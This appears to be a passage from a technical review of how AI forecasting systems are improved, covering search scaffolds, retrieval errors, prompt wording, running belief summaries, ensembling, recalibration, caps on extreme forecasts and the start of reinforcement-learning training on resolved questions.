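An agent that can search freely may search aimlessly. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026) introduces AuditForecast, a scaffold meant to prevent this by having the agent choose a quantitative model before doing most of its research. If the question is whether a share price will end the month above $200, the agent might choose a standard formula that treats price movements as random. It then looks up the share's current price and volatility (how much the price tends to move) and uses the formula to calculate a base probability.

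It then searches for developments that the formula leaves out and gives each one a multiplier for the odds. If the base probability is 30%, the odds are 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. Good news with a multiplier of 1.5 raises the odds to 0.64, a probability of 39%.

Cao and colleagues compared this with a version that searched first and chose its formula afterwards. Choosing the formula first cut the average number of searches from 23.9 to 11.7 and improved the Brier score of the base probability from 0.0882 to 0.0802. The test covered only 37 events, too few to reliably detect a gap smaller than about 0.02, so the improvement in accuracy may be luck. The drop in searches is easier to believe, because AuditForecast also ran far fewer searches than each of three "deep research" agents on a separate set of 142 questions. Its forecasts on those questions were also more accurate.

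A larger test of the complete scaffold, AuditForecast, used live questions from April and May 2026. With GPT-5.4 on Polymarket questions, it scored 0.1225, better than an ordinary search agent (0.1342) and the market price (0.1494). The improvement can't be attributed to better search alone, because the scaffold also changes how the model reasons. The benefit also depended on having a suitable formula. AuditForecast improved the score by 0.034 on cryptocurrency questions but by only 0.002 on sports.

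### Does the search provider matter?

Metaculus has found no consistent winner among search providers, although Alur and colleagues found that one provider beat another. In Metaculus' spring 2026 tournament, eleven bots used the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with different research set-ups. According to its *FutureEval Spring Results*, the bot using Perplexity's Sonar Pro came first with an average peer score of 3.47 (95% confidence interval −2.04 to 8.99), and the one using AskNews, a news search service, scored 3.23 (−0.29 to 6.76). An earlier comparison by Metaculus (2026) covered three seasons in 2025 and found that the leading provider changed from one season to the next.

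This is weak evidence that all providers are equally good. One of the eleven bots did no research, and even its confidence interval overlapped with that of AskNews. The contest was too noisy to show that research helps or to rank the companies that supply it.

There is better evidence that the choice of source makes no difference on most questions. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) tested eight models with filtered web search and with a fixed archive. All eight did slightly better with web search, but 209 of the 233 questions showed no consistent difference.

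Using several research sources might help more than finding the best one, though the evidence has weakened. In Metaculus's autumn 2025 survey of bot makers, the number of research sources a bot used correlated with its score at 0.42. In the spring 2026 survey, *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best?*, the correlation was 0.19 and not statistically significant. Even the higher correlation might exist only because people who set up several sources also put more work into the rest of their bots.

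### When retrieval makes forecasts worse

*Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2025) found that news can easily make forecasts worse. Four models answered 150 questions with and without ten news snippets, which a search engine had returned for the text of the question. This is about the simplest form of one-shot retrieval. With news, average accuracy fell from 64% to 62%. GPT-5 improved from 63% to 66%, while the three older models got worse. News helped on finance and sports but hurt on entertainment and technology. The figures for each subject are unreliable because they rest on only 25 questions, but the models' written reasoning shows how the errors arose.

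One question was whether the S&P 500 share index would be above 6,050 on 13 June 2025. Without news, a model correctly predicted No, because the index was struggling to get past 6,000 and few trading days were left. When given news of "record highs", it switched to Yes. Another question was whether US tariffs on China would be above 150% by the end of June. The model switched from a correct No to Yes when given headlines that such a rise was likely, although the question counted only tariffs the government had actually imposed.

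Irrelevant articles can even make a model misinterpret the question. One question was whether applications for MATS would open in March. A model without news correctly interpreted MATS as an academic programme that recruits every spring. The search results were mostly about the Mid-America Trucking Show, a trade fair with the same initials, so the model with news answered about the fair and got the question wrong.

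Bot makers in Metaculus tournaments report another mistake, in which a bot decides that an open question has already resolved and gives a probability near 0% or 100%. A logarithmic score penalizes this heavily if the forecast is wrong. An old article about a similar event could cause the mistake. Metaculus's standard prompt guards against it by telling the model that the resolution criteria "have not yet been satisfied". False reports are harder to guard against. In *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026), a single fake article among the search results often reversed a forecast.

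### Finding evidence and weighing it

Most of the improvement from search comes from information that isn't in the model's weights. Musk's announcement would have helped almost any forecaster, so a better score after reading it isn't evidence of better judgment. A forecaster needs judgment to decide how far to trust Musk's dates, or whether talk of a tariff will become policy.

*Forecast-Dojo* suggests that searching more is not enough. When the 12 models kept notebooks, those that recorded more new evidence improved more over the course of an event (a correlation of 0.74), while the number of searches was only weakly related to improvement (0.31). The notes may not be the cause, because better models may be better at both recording evidence and forecasting. Developers can also train a model to do better research.

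A model may find the right evidence and still not use it well. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) gave small models either the latest news item on a question or the full sequence of items, and the full sequence brought no consistent improvement. Cao and colleagues found a similar problem when they compared GPT-5.4's stock forecasts inside AuditForecast with what happened later. News of a ceasefire involving Iran had driven a broad rise in share prices. The model often mentioned the ceasefire in its search summaries but included it as a factor in only about half of its forecasts.

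## Do reasoning prompts and structured procedures help?

A model that has found the right evidence still has to turn it into a probability. The simplest way to influence this step is to add instructions to the prompt. Many of these instructions come from research on human forecasters. More elaborate procedures have the model keep written notes as it works, or divide the job among several copies of the model.

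### What the prompts ask for

Many forecasting prompts tell the model to start from the base rate, which is how often similar events have happened. The hard part is deciding which cases count as similar. Suppose a question asks on 1 October whether a prime minister will leave office by the end of the year (the numbers here are invented). If prime ministers left office in 12 of the last 200 quarters, the base rate is 6%. But if this prime minister has just lost her majority, and three of the ten earlier prime ministers in her position left within three months, the base rate for that group is 30%. The second group is more relevant but very small, so a forecaster might settle on about 25%.

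A Bayesian prompt asks the model to update a starting probability with each new piece of evidence. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more likely the evidence is if the event will happen than if it won't. Suppose a prime minister has a 6% chance of leaving this quarter, which gives odds of 0.06/0.94, or about 0.064. If senior ministers resign in 40% of the quarters in which a prime minister leaves and in 5% of the others, news of such resignations multiplies the odds by 8, to 0.51, which is a probability of 34%. A second article about the same resignations is not new evidence, so a forecaster who multiplies by 8 again will wrongly arrive at 80%.

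Other prompts ask for arguments on both sides, or break the question into parts. To forecast whether parliament will pass a bill, the model might estimate the chance that the bill gets through committee, then the chance that parliament passes it if it gets that far, and multiply the two. Some prompts assign the model a persona, such as a superforecaster, or have it write a debate between characters.

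### Tests of prompt wording

Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, compared 37 prompts with a control that only asked for a probability. GPT-4o and three other models of its generation answered 100 ForecastBench questions without searching for news. In these selected results, a negative number means the prompt improved the Brier score.

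| What the prompt asks for | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| How many of 100 similar cases would end in the event | −0.014 |
| The base rate, then an adjustment | −0.011 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | −0.011 |
| Arguments for and against | −0.009 |
| A superforecaster persona | −0.001 |
| Breaking the question into parts | +0.008 |
| A dialogue between two people who disagree | +0.009 |
| Bayesian updating | +0.030 |
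| Five candidate answers, then a choice of the best | +0.033 |

Only the last two effects in the table were statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons, and both were harmful. A simpler analysis also found significant gains for the first two prompts, but it treated four models' answers to the same question as independent.

The experiment was too small to rule out modest benefits. The paired differences typically had a standard deviation of about 0.11, and each prompt had about 390 comparisons with the control. Even if all the comparisons were independent, the test would reliably detect only gaps of about 0.016 or more, so asking for a base rate may still help a little. Some of the questions also left little to reason about, such as whether a French weather station would record a higher temperature a week later.

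The Bayesian prompt made the models more confident. Their forecasts were on average 20 percentage points from 50%, compared with 13 for the control. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the models imitated the form of Bayesian updating without the underlying reasoning. Counting the same evidence twice, as in the prime minister example, would also produce overconfidence, although the study did not test for this. Greater confidence can't fully explain why the Bayesian prompt made forecasts worse, because step-by-step reasoning also moved forecasts away from 50% (to an average of 17 points) without making them worse.

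In a second study, the team combined the more promising prompts and added others from published research and from OpenAI's and Anthropic's prompt-writing tools. They also included the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini, which OpenAI trained to work through a problem before answering. None of the 18 prompts significantly improved accuracy. The reasoning prompt from Halawi and colleagues' system made almost no difference (+0.003), which fits their finding that careful prompts added little. One prompt written by superforecasters worsened the score by 0.023. It asked for odds at several stages and a percentage at the end, so some models may have confused the two.

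### Letting software write the prompt

People may be bad at guessing which instructions suit a model. In *Analysis of Automated Prompt Engineering for Forecasting* (2025), Wilson, an engineer at Metaculus, used software to search for better ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 25 prompts, and the program tested each on 112 open Metaculus questions, supplying recent news. Gemini then altered and combined the five best to produce another 25, and the process repeated until there were 100 prompts. Wilson tested the best prompts on 230 other questions.

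To avoid waiting for the questions to resolve, Wilson scored the forecasts against the Metaculus community's. If the community's probability is $c$ and the bot's is $p$, the expected baseline score is

$$100 \times \left[c\,(1 + \log_2 p) + (1 - c)\,(1 + \log_2(1 - p))\right]$$

This is the baseline score the bot would earn on average if the community were exactly right. It removes the luck of individual outcomes but penalizes a bot for knowing more than the community. When the community forecast is 80%, a bot that agrees scores 28, while a bot with good reason to say 95% scores only 8.

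| Model | Metaculus's usual prompt | Best new prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | −6.4 | 11.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 | 21.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.3 | 18.1 |

The highest possible score was 38.8. The gain for GPT-4.1-nano, a very small model that had been doing worse than a constant forecast of 50%, was statistically significant. The gain for GPT-4.1 was less certain, and DeepSeek-R1, the only one of the three trained to reason at length, did no better with the new prompts. However, the usual prompt was already quite structured, with instructions to give the time remaining, the outcome if nothing changed and a scenario for each answer, and to put extra weight on the status quo. DeepSeek-R1's result therefore doesn't show that it could do without instructions altogether.

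The prompts written for GPT-4.1 relied heavily on having one side attack a forecast while another defends it. They also raised the scores of OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano and o4-mini, but lowered those of DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.

The gain for GPT-4.1 did not carry over to live questions. In May 2026 Metaculus published a second round of prompt optimization along with results from its autumn 2025 tournament. In that tournament, the prompt tuned to match the community averaged +2.76 points per question, compared with +4.71 for the ordinary prompt. Each bot answered about 350 questions, so luck may account for some of the difference. Another possible reason is that the community forecasts used for tuning were out of date. The software had also scored each prompt on a single forecast, whereas the tournament bots combined several.

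Prompts with "Bayesian" in their titles did poorly in both rounds. Wilson noticed this in the first round from only a quick look through the results, which is weak evidence on its own, but it is consistent with the larger effect that Schoenegger and colleagues measured.

### Keeping a running record of beliefs

Murphy's Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster has the model rewrite a structured summary after each search. The summary contains the model's current probability, its confidence, the evidence on each side and the open questions. The model then chooses its next action, and it can take up to ten steps. Despite the system's name, the model writes down a new probability after reading the new evidence, rather than calculating one with Bayes' rule.

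In one example, the question was whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. The model began at 50% and fell to 5% after its first search because attempts to rename places usually fail. It rose to 65% after finding that President Trump had ordered the change and that Google Maps had adopted it. Several more searches turned up little. Before submitting its forecast, the model reconsidered signs that the site used static map images, which someone would have to redraw, and dropped to 28%. The answer was No. The other four runs missed this point, and the average of all five forecasts was 57%.

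Murphy tested whether the summary helps by running the same agent without it, but with the same tools and a full history of its searches. The test covered 400 question-date instances from ForecastBench, split equally between market and dataset questions. Both versions saw the market price on market questions, and each forecast was the average of five runs. The results use ForecastBench's Brier Index, where higher is better.

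| Model | Index without summary | Change with summary (95% interval) | Change on market questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.16 | +3.00 (1.95 to 4.25) | +5.34 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.26 | +1.99 (1.12 to 3.02) | +4.06 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.18 | −0.42 (−0.86 to 0.00) | −0.62 |

Nearly all the improvement came from market questions. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the improvement was equivalent to lowering the Brier score on those questions from about 0.045 to 0.025.

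The market price scored 81.5 on the market questions. Without the summary, all three models scored between 78.9 and 80.4, so their research left them with worse forecasts than the market price in their prompt. With the summary, the two Gemini models scored 84.2 and 83.1. The summary may have helped partly by keeping the models from drifting away from the price during a long search. The spread between runs on market questions fell by about two thirds for both Gemini models but rose slightly for GPT-5.4, which fits that explanation. Murphy does not know why the summary helped only some models, and suggests that it may also have led to better search queries.

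Murphy compared this procedure with explicit Bayesian updating on 80 questions. For the explicit version, Gemini 3 Flash rated each search result from 0 to 10 for how typical it would be if the event were going to happen, $r_t(1)$, and if it were not, $r_t(0)$. The program then updated the starting probability $p_0$:

$$\log\frac{p_T}{1-p_T} = \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + \alpha \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log\frac{r_t(1)+0.5}{r_t(0)+0.5}$$

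With α = 1, ratings of 8 and 3 would multiply the odds by 8.5/3.5, or about 2.4. A smaller α weakens every update to allow for search results that repeat one another. The best version used an α of 0.35, which reduces that multiplier to about 1.4. It scored 65.7 on the Brier Index, compared with 63.1 for the starting probabilities and 70.4 for the model's own updates from the same evidence. The formula's gain was only about a third of the gain from the model's own updates, even though Murphy had chosen α on the same 80 questions. Language models may be worse at judging the strength of one piece of evidence than at judging a whole body of it.

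All of these results come from backtests, and the 400 instances cover just two forecast dates in autumn 2025. The benefit for the Gemini models is well outside the margin of error, but nobody has shown that it holds in live forecasting.

### Debates, planners and simulated societies

Developers can also divide the reasoning among several agents. Wang, Bian and colleagues (2026) tested three ways of doing this in *SocietyBench*, using the same base model, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro. They took five real events, including the dispute over a US ban on TikTok, and changed the names and dates so that models would not recognize the events. At 25 points in each story, the systems estimated the probabilities and dates of later developments.

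| System | Probability score | Date score | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao alone | 64.3 | 62.6 | 63.4 |
| LangGraph, which plans and then solves | 62.0 | 62.3 | 62.1 |
| AutoGen, a debate between agents | 58.5 | 62.5 | 60.5 |
| MiroFish, a simulated society | 63.7 | 62.4 | 63.1 |

None of the three improved on the base model. The debate did the most damage, almost entirely to its probabilities.

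The scoring rule makes this result hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues score probabilities by their average distance from the outcome, which is not a proper scoring rule. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 70% will be off by 0.42 on average, and one who says 100% by only 0.30. A debate that made the model suitably cautious could therefore worsen its score. Wang and colleagues checked that their ranking of language models holds under the Brier score, but they didn't show whether the debate would still look harmful. The experiment also used only one base model and gave the agents no additional web search, so it shows little about systems whose agents divide up research.

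*Helpful vs. Harmful Complexity for Forecasting* (2025), a small test by a participant in an AI forecasting tournament, did include research. It compared versions of a bot on 30 Metaculus questions. The complex versions used separate steps to search, summarize and forecast. Using three searches instead of one made no detectable difference (p = 0.9), whether the searches came from one model or three. A single call to the same model, GPT-5-mini, with web search enabled did significantly better than the most complex version, and a single call to the newer GPT-5.1 did better still.

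The participant measured accuracy by closeness to the community forecast, as Wilson had, and left one question out of the main analysis because every bot had misread it. The single call also let the model search and reason together, so its advantage may come from agentic search rather than simplicity. With so few questions, the result mainly suggests that extra steps can make forecasts worse.

### Notes from past forecasts

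A scaffold can also carry lessons from one question to the next, as Chang and colleagues' memory system does. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related system that turns records of past forecasts into written "skills". The forecasting model uses these skills on new questions, without any change to its weights.

Unlike Chang and colleagues' notes, which draw on outcomes, these skills come from a judge model that reviews how the agent searched and reasoned and picks out useful methods without seeing how the questions resolved. The system does use outcomes to train the model's weights and to generate harder practice questions.

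The Brier score improved from 0.135 to 0.128 with skills from 88 past forecasts, to 0.123 with skills from 186, and to 0.122 with skills from 262. These gains were levelling off, although Chen and colleagues describe the whole system as a step towards recursive self-improvement. They say the later skills mostly covered subjects that seldom came up in the test. The evaluation used questions that resolved the next day, so it is unclear whether the skills would help with longer-range forecasts.

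With the skills, the agent made 44% fewer tool calls when researching questions built from a standard template, with no loss of accuracy. On more varied questions, it made 13% more calls, and its average error on numerical answers fell from 3.4% to 2.3%.

A model's reflections on its own record don't always help. In *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Self-Improve on Forecasting*, a University of Georgia thesis, Kacholia had nine models analyse their past performance and revise their prompts. Their forecasting did not improve, even though some were reasoning models. The more successful systems may have done better because they stored specific lessons and retrieved the relevant ones, while a revised prompt has to work for every question.

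### Do models that reason unprompted need less help?

The evidence is mixed on whether newer models gain less from prompts. A model that already considers base rates and counterarguments should gain less from an instruction to do so. Consistent with this, DeepSeek-R1 did not improve in Wilson's experiment, nor did GPT-5.4 in Murphy's. But o4-mini, also a reasoning model, scored higher with the prompts written for GPT-4.1, and in Murphy's test Gemini 3.1 Pro gained more from the summary than the smaller Gemini 3 Flash. The older models that Schoenegger and colleagues tested gained little from prompts, so the benefit had little room to shrink in newer models.

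GPT-5.4 can also benefit from a different kind of procedure. In Cao and colleagues' live test, it forecast Polymarket questions more accurately with AuditForecast, which starts from a calculated base probability, than as an ordinary search agent. The calculation gives the model something it might not have produced by itself, whereas telling it to be careful probably does not.

Tournament results don't suggest that scaffolds in general are becoming less useful. Metaculus enters simple bots that use a single prompt, and the best of them fell from 2nd place in the second quarter of 2025 to 14th that autumn and 18th in spring 2026. Metaculus attributes this to better agent scaffolding among the other entrants. Those scaffolds also include search and ways of combining forecasts, so the decline shows little about reasoning procedures. In *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best?*, Metaculus advises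 working more on research features than on reasoning features.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of a model's ability to reason. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1 come from different companies and differ in many other ways, as do GPT-5.4 and the Gemini models. A better test would use the same procedure on one model with extended reasoning on and off, and enough live questions to detect a Brier score difference of about 0.01.

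## What do averaging and recalibration add?

After a model has done its research and reasoning, a scaffold can still improve the forecast with arithmetic. The simplest step is to run the model several times and average the answers. In Murphy's WorldAtlas example, five runs used the same model, tools and instructions, but one ended at 28% and the other four averaged about 64% because the runs had followed different searches.

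### Why averaging helps

Suppose two forecasters give an event 60% and 90%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.01, with a mean of 0.085. The average forecast, 75%, scores 0.0625. The difference, 0.0225, is the variance of the two forecasts: each is 0.15 from their average, and 0.15² = 0.0225. The difference would be the same if the event did not happen. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, give the general rule. For $K$ forecasts $p_1, \ldots, p_K$ with average $\bar{p}$, and outcome $y$,

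$$(\bar{p} - y)^2 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_k - y)^2 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_k - \bar{p})^2$$

The last term can't be negative, so the average forecast never scores worse than the individual forecasts do on average. It can still score worse than the best of them, as it does here, but nobody knows in advance which one will be best.

On 498 ForecastBench questions, Alur and colleagues improved their system's score from 0.1182 with a single run to 0.1140 by averaging ten runs. Taking the median, or dropping the highest and lowest forecasts before averaging, changed the result by only 0.0002. On a set of 1,610 market forecasts, most of the improvement came from the first five runs, and going up to 15 added little. Murphy also found that accuracy improved as the number of runs rose from one to five. Five runs on 400 questions cost Murphy about $250, or roughly 12 cents per run on each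 question.

### Shared errors limit the gain

Averaging forecasts cancels only the errors they don't share. Murphy's average of 57% on WorldAtlas scored 0.32, worse than a forecast of 50% would have, because four of the five runs missed the same point.

If $K$ forecasters have unbiased errors of equal size, and the errors of any two have a correlation of $\rho$, then averaging divides the expected squared error by

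$$\frac{K}{1 + (K-1)\rho}$$

This is the number of independent forecasters the group is worth. It equals $K$ when errors are uncorrelated, but can never exceed $1/\rho$ when they are positively correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of different language models. At that level, three models are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and a thousand are worth only 1.3. (The paper gives 1.3 for three models, but that is the limit for any number of models.) Some correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising outcome increases every sensible forecaster's error.

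A weaker forecaster can therefore be a better addition than a strong one, as Xu and colleagues point out. Take a forecaster with a Brier score of 0.090. Averaging its forecasts with those of an equally good one whose errors correlate with its own at 0.9 lowers the score to 0.0855. A weaker partner that scores 0.109 alone, but whose errors correlate at only 0.5, lowers it to 0.0745. (These numbers are invented, and assume unbiased errors.)

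Aitchison and colleagues at the forecasting company Mantic found this pattern when they looked for the best combination of five forecasts on 113 Metaculus questions. The best combination used four models, one of them fine-tuned. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own, but leaving it out lowered the combination's baseline score by 1.7 points. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1, because their forecasts were so similar that either model could replace the other. The researchers gave no confidence intervals, and they chose and scored the combinations on the same questions, so this exact mix may not be the best one elsewhere.

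Averaging a system's forecasts with market prices can help even more. On Alur and colleagues' 1,610 market forecasts, their system scored 0.126 and the market scored 0.111. A weighted average that gave the system about a third of the weight scored 0.106, better than either. On the 76 ForecastBench market questions, where the system already scored better than the market, combining the two did not help.

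### The "silicon crowd"

The best-known early test of a machine crowd is *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024), which put 31 questions from a Metaculus tournament to twelve models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, three times each. The models' median answers scored 0.20, and the human forecasters' median answers scored 0.19. The difference was not significant, and the team concluded that the machine crowd rivalled the human one.

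FutureSearch criticized this study's test of equivalence because a constant forecast of 50% would have passed it. FutureSearch adds that, by the same test, the combined forecasts of superforecasters (0.146) would be no better than those of all participants on a public forecasting site (0.195). This implication is awkward because Philip Tetlock, whose research made superforecasters famous, co-wrote the paper. FutureSearch also notes that nine of the twelve models had no internet access. The human crowd was at a disadvantage too, since the study took the crowd's median forecast within about two days of each question opening.

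The results also show the limits of averaging. GPT-4 alone scored 0.15, better than the whole crowd, although 31 questions are too few to be sure it is the better forecaster. The models shared a bias towards "yes". Their average forecast was 57%, but only 45% of the events happened. Adding more models with the same bias would not have removed it.

### Averaging probabilities or log-odds

A system can combine forecasts by converting the probabilities to log-odds, averaging those and converting back. For forecasts of 60% and 90%, this gives 79%, while averaging the probabilities directly gives 75%. The log-odds scale stretches out near 0% and 100%, so very confident forecasts count for more.

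Averaging log-odds instead of probabilities helps when the confident forecaster is right, but it removes the guarantee that the combined forecast's Brier score will be at least as good as the mean of the individual scores. If two runs give 50% and 1% and the event happens, their mean score is 0.615. Averaging the probabilities gives 25.5%, which scores 0.555. Averaging the log-odds gives 9%, which scores 0.826.

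Murphy compared averaging probabilities with averaging log-odds on 400 ForecastBench instances, without showing the model any market prices. Averaging log-odds gave a small but inconsistent improvement. Murphy suggests a practical reason to use it anyway, which is that it limits the effect of crashed runs, which the system records as 50%. If the other four runs give 95%, a crashed run lowers the combined forecast by nine points when probabilities are averaged, but by only four when log-odds are averaged.

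Murphy also tried moving the combined forecast towards 50% when the runs disagree, and chose the strength of this adjustment by cross-validation, which repeatedly fits a method on some questions and tests it on others. The chosen strength was zero, which left the ordinary average of log-odds.

### Can a model combine forecasts better than arithmetic?

An average ignores the reasons behind each forecast, so a model that reads them should in principle do better, but early evidence was discouraging. When Schoenegger and colleagues showed GPT-4 the human median and let it revise its forecasts, its score improved from 0.17 to 0.14. Averaging its original forecasts with the human median gave a slightly better score of 0.13.

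Alur and colleagues tested three ways for a model to combine ten forecasts:

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Model picks the best forecast | 0.1191 |
| Model reads all ten and writes its own | 0.1168 |
| Plain average | 0.1140 |
| Supervisor model, with further searches | 0.1125 |

A model that only read the forecasts did worse than the plain average. Alur and colleagues looked through its reasoning and found that it gave too much weight to outliers. The supervisor instead searches for information on the points where the agents disagree, then gives a new forecast and rates its confidence in the change. The new forecast replaces the average only if that confidence is high.

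The supervisor's advantage over the average is only 0.0015. Alur and colleagues' two figures for a single run, 0.1182 and 0.1199, differ by about as much, so the advantage may be due to chance. In a preliminary test on ForecastBench questions, Murphy found that a similar method did worse than a plain average, but did not publish the scores. The test was not an exact replication, because Murphy's final model saw each run's reasoning but not the probabilities. Murphy's description also does not mention a rule of keeping the average unless the supervisor is confident, and that rule may matter.

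Better research may leave a supervisor with fewer large disagreements to resolve. Metaculus cites an experiment by a developer named Berman in which iterative search cut the share of cases with such disagreements from 21% to 6%.

### Platt scaling

Averaging can leave forecasts too close to 50%. Suppose two forecasters start at 50%, each finds a different piece of evidence, and each arrives at 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone who had seen both pieces would multiply the odds by 2.33 twice and arrive at 84%. If both had found the same evidence, 70% would be right. Runs of one model share much of their evidence, so their average usually needs some correction, but less than if their evidence were entirely different.

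Individual language models also hedge. Alur and colleagues observed that they tend to forecast about 60% when 85% would be justified, and suggest that training on human feedback causes this.

Platt scaling corrects such habits with two numbers, $a$ and $b$, which developers usually fit on past forecasts:

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a \log\frac{p}{1-p} + b$$

Here $p$ is the original forecast and $p'$ the corrected one. If $a$ is above 1, forecasts move away from 50%, and if it is below 1 they move closer. A forecast of 70% has log-odds of 0.85. With $a$ = 1.5 and $b$ = 0, this becomes 1.27, or about 78%. The exponent that the winning team in the IARPA tournament applied to its combined forecasts had the same effect as $a$. $b$ shifts every forecast towards "yes" or "no". With $a$ = 1, a $b$ of −0.48 would turn the silicon crowd's average of 57% into 45%.

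The correction can make forecasts worse. Moving a 70% forecast to 78% improves its Brier score from 0.09 to 0.05 if the event happens, but worsens it from 0.49 to 0.61 if it does not. The change improves the average score only if more than 74% of events forecast at 70% happen.

Alur and colleagues set $a$ to √3, about 1.73, a value from earlier theoretical work, to avoid fitting it to their test questions. This lowered the score of the plain average from 0.1140 to 0.1076, a larger gain than averaging had brought. Applying the same correction to averaged log-odds gave 0.1085, so the choice of average hardly mattered. When they instead fitted the formula to Halawi and colleagues' older questions, the score was 0.1104, so a correction learned on one set of questions lost nearly half its value on another. The complete system, including the supervisor, also scored 0.1076, so it is unclear whether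 the supervisor still adds anything after recalibration.

Platt scaling can also improve human forecasts, which supports FutureSearch's objection to recalibrating only FiveThirtyNine. The best value of $a$ for the superforecasters' median on these questions was 1.72.

Metaculus found a larger gain in its own tournaments. Recalibrating bots' forecasts from the first two quarters of 2025 improved their Brier scores by 0.016 on yes/no questions and by 0.005 on multiple-choice questions, and both gains were highly significant. But Murphy found no statistically clear gain with the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro. In preliminary tests with Kimi K2.5, recalibration raised the Brier Index by 0.7 points when the model saw the market price and by 1.5 when it did not. Murphy attributes the smaller gain to the price already keeping forecasts at a sensible level. Recalibration did not help Halawi and colleagues'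 system. Developers should therefore check recent forecasts from their own system before applying a correction that worked for another.

### Capping extreme forecasts

A cap stops forecasts from going beyond a chosen limit, such as 5% and 95%. On Metaculus's baseline score, this protects a bot from rare but very expensive mistakes:

| Forecast | Score if right | Score if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | +93 | −332 |
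| 99% | +99 | −564 |
| 99.9% | +100 | −897 |

Lowering a 99% forecast to 95% reduces the score by 6 points if the forecast is right and raises it by 232 if it is wrong. The cap therefore improves the average score if more than about 2.5% of such forecasts are wrong. Even a bot with otherwise excellent judgment can easily exceed that rate if it sometimes misreads a question or mistakes old news for a resolution. A wrong forecast at 100% would score minus infinity, which is why Aitchison and colleagues kept their forecasts between 5% and 95%. Murphy's system normally uses limits of 2% and 98%.

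In Metaculus's autumn 2025 survey, prizewinners who capped their forecasts tended to score higher than those who did not (a correlation of 0.48, p = 0.005). This was the strongest correlation among the many habits the survey covered, so some of it may be due to chance. Careful developers may also be more likely to use caps.

A cap also lowers a bot's score when outcomes are nearly certain. In Murphy's test set, 20 ForecastBench questions asked whether a type of conflict event in some country would jump to more than ten times its usual level, and none did. A bot that never forecasts below 5% would lose about 7 points on each of these questions compared with a forecast of 0%.

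### What arithmetic can't repair

Platt scaling with a positive $a$ never changes the order of a set of forecasts. If a model gives a coup 30% and an election upset 20%, the coup will still have the higher probability after the correction. Recalibration can therefore make the probabilities more accurate, but it can't improve discrimination, which is how well the forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't. A cap can slightly reduce discrimination by turning 96% and 99% into the same forecast.

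Murphy tested a partial exception, a version of Platt scaling with a separate shift for each source of questions. The model tended to be overconfident on Polymarket questions and underconfident on French temperature data, so a single shift could not suit both. Separate shifts add information about the type of question, so they can reorder forecasts from different sources, though not forecasts from the same source.

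Averaging can improve both calibration and discrimination. Suppose only the first of two events happens. One run gives them 60% and 70%, which is the wrong order, and another gives them 80% and 40%. The averages, 70% and 55%, put them in the right order. Averaging also moderates forecasts that were overconfident by chance. But it can't add a fact none of the runs found, or correct a misjudgment they all share.

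## What does training on resolved questions add when the evidence is supplied?

Fine-tuning could in principle correct a misjudgment that every run of a model shares, which averaging and recalibration can't do. In the simplest kind of fine-tuning, researchers gather news about each training question beforehand, put it in the prompt, and train the model only to turn that news into a probability. *FutureWorld* (2026) points out that this gives the model no practice at finding evidence. Teaching it to search requires a different set-up.

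### The training loop

Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, a public recipe for training forecasters, gives the example of a prediction market on whether Real Madrid would beat Paris Saint-Germain on 9 July 2025. The prompt contains the question, the resolution rule, the closing time and six summaries of background material stored the day before the match, including one on the Paris club's season, but not the market price. The result can't be in the training data of a model whose data ends in early 2025, but the researchers know that Real Madrid did not win. Nobody has to label such questions by hand, because the events themselves reveal the answers, as Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues emphasize in *Future-as-Label* (2026).

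The model answers the prompt several times, 32 in this recipe, and gives different probabilities because its reasoning varies randomly. A program scores each answer against the outcome and compares the score with the group's average. It then adjusts the model's weights to make the reasoning and answers that scored above average more likely and the others less likely. The process repeats with new questions.

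This is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. If $p_i$ is one of the sampled forecasts and $y$ is the outcome (1 or 0), the usual formulas with a Brier reward are

$$R_i = -(p_i - y)^2, \qquad A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}$$

where $\bar{R}$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. The advantage $A_i$ sets the direction and strength of the push that each answer receives. Suppose a group consists of forecasts of 10%, 20% and 30%, and the event does not happen. The rewards are −0.01, −0.04 and −0.09, with a mean of about −0.047, so training encourages the first two answers and discourages the third. Dividing by $\sigma_R$ looks like harmless housekeeping, and in mathematics or coding it mostly is. In forecasting it teaches the wrong probabilities.

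### Imitation and preference training

The older approach is to train a model to imitate reasoning that led to good forecasts. Halawi and colleagues did this with GPT-4 and suggested repeating the process, with each trained model writing the examples for the next round. This method treats every selected answer as correct and makes no use of the rejected ones.

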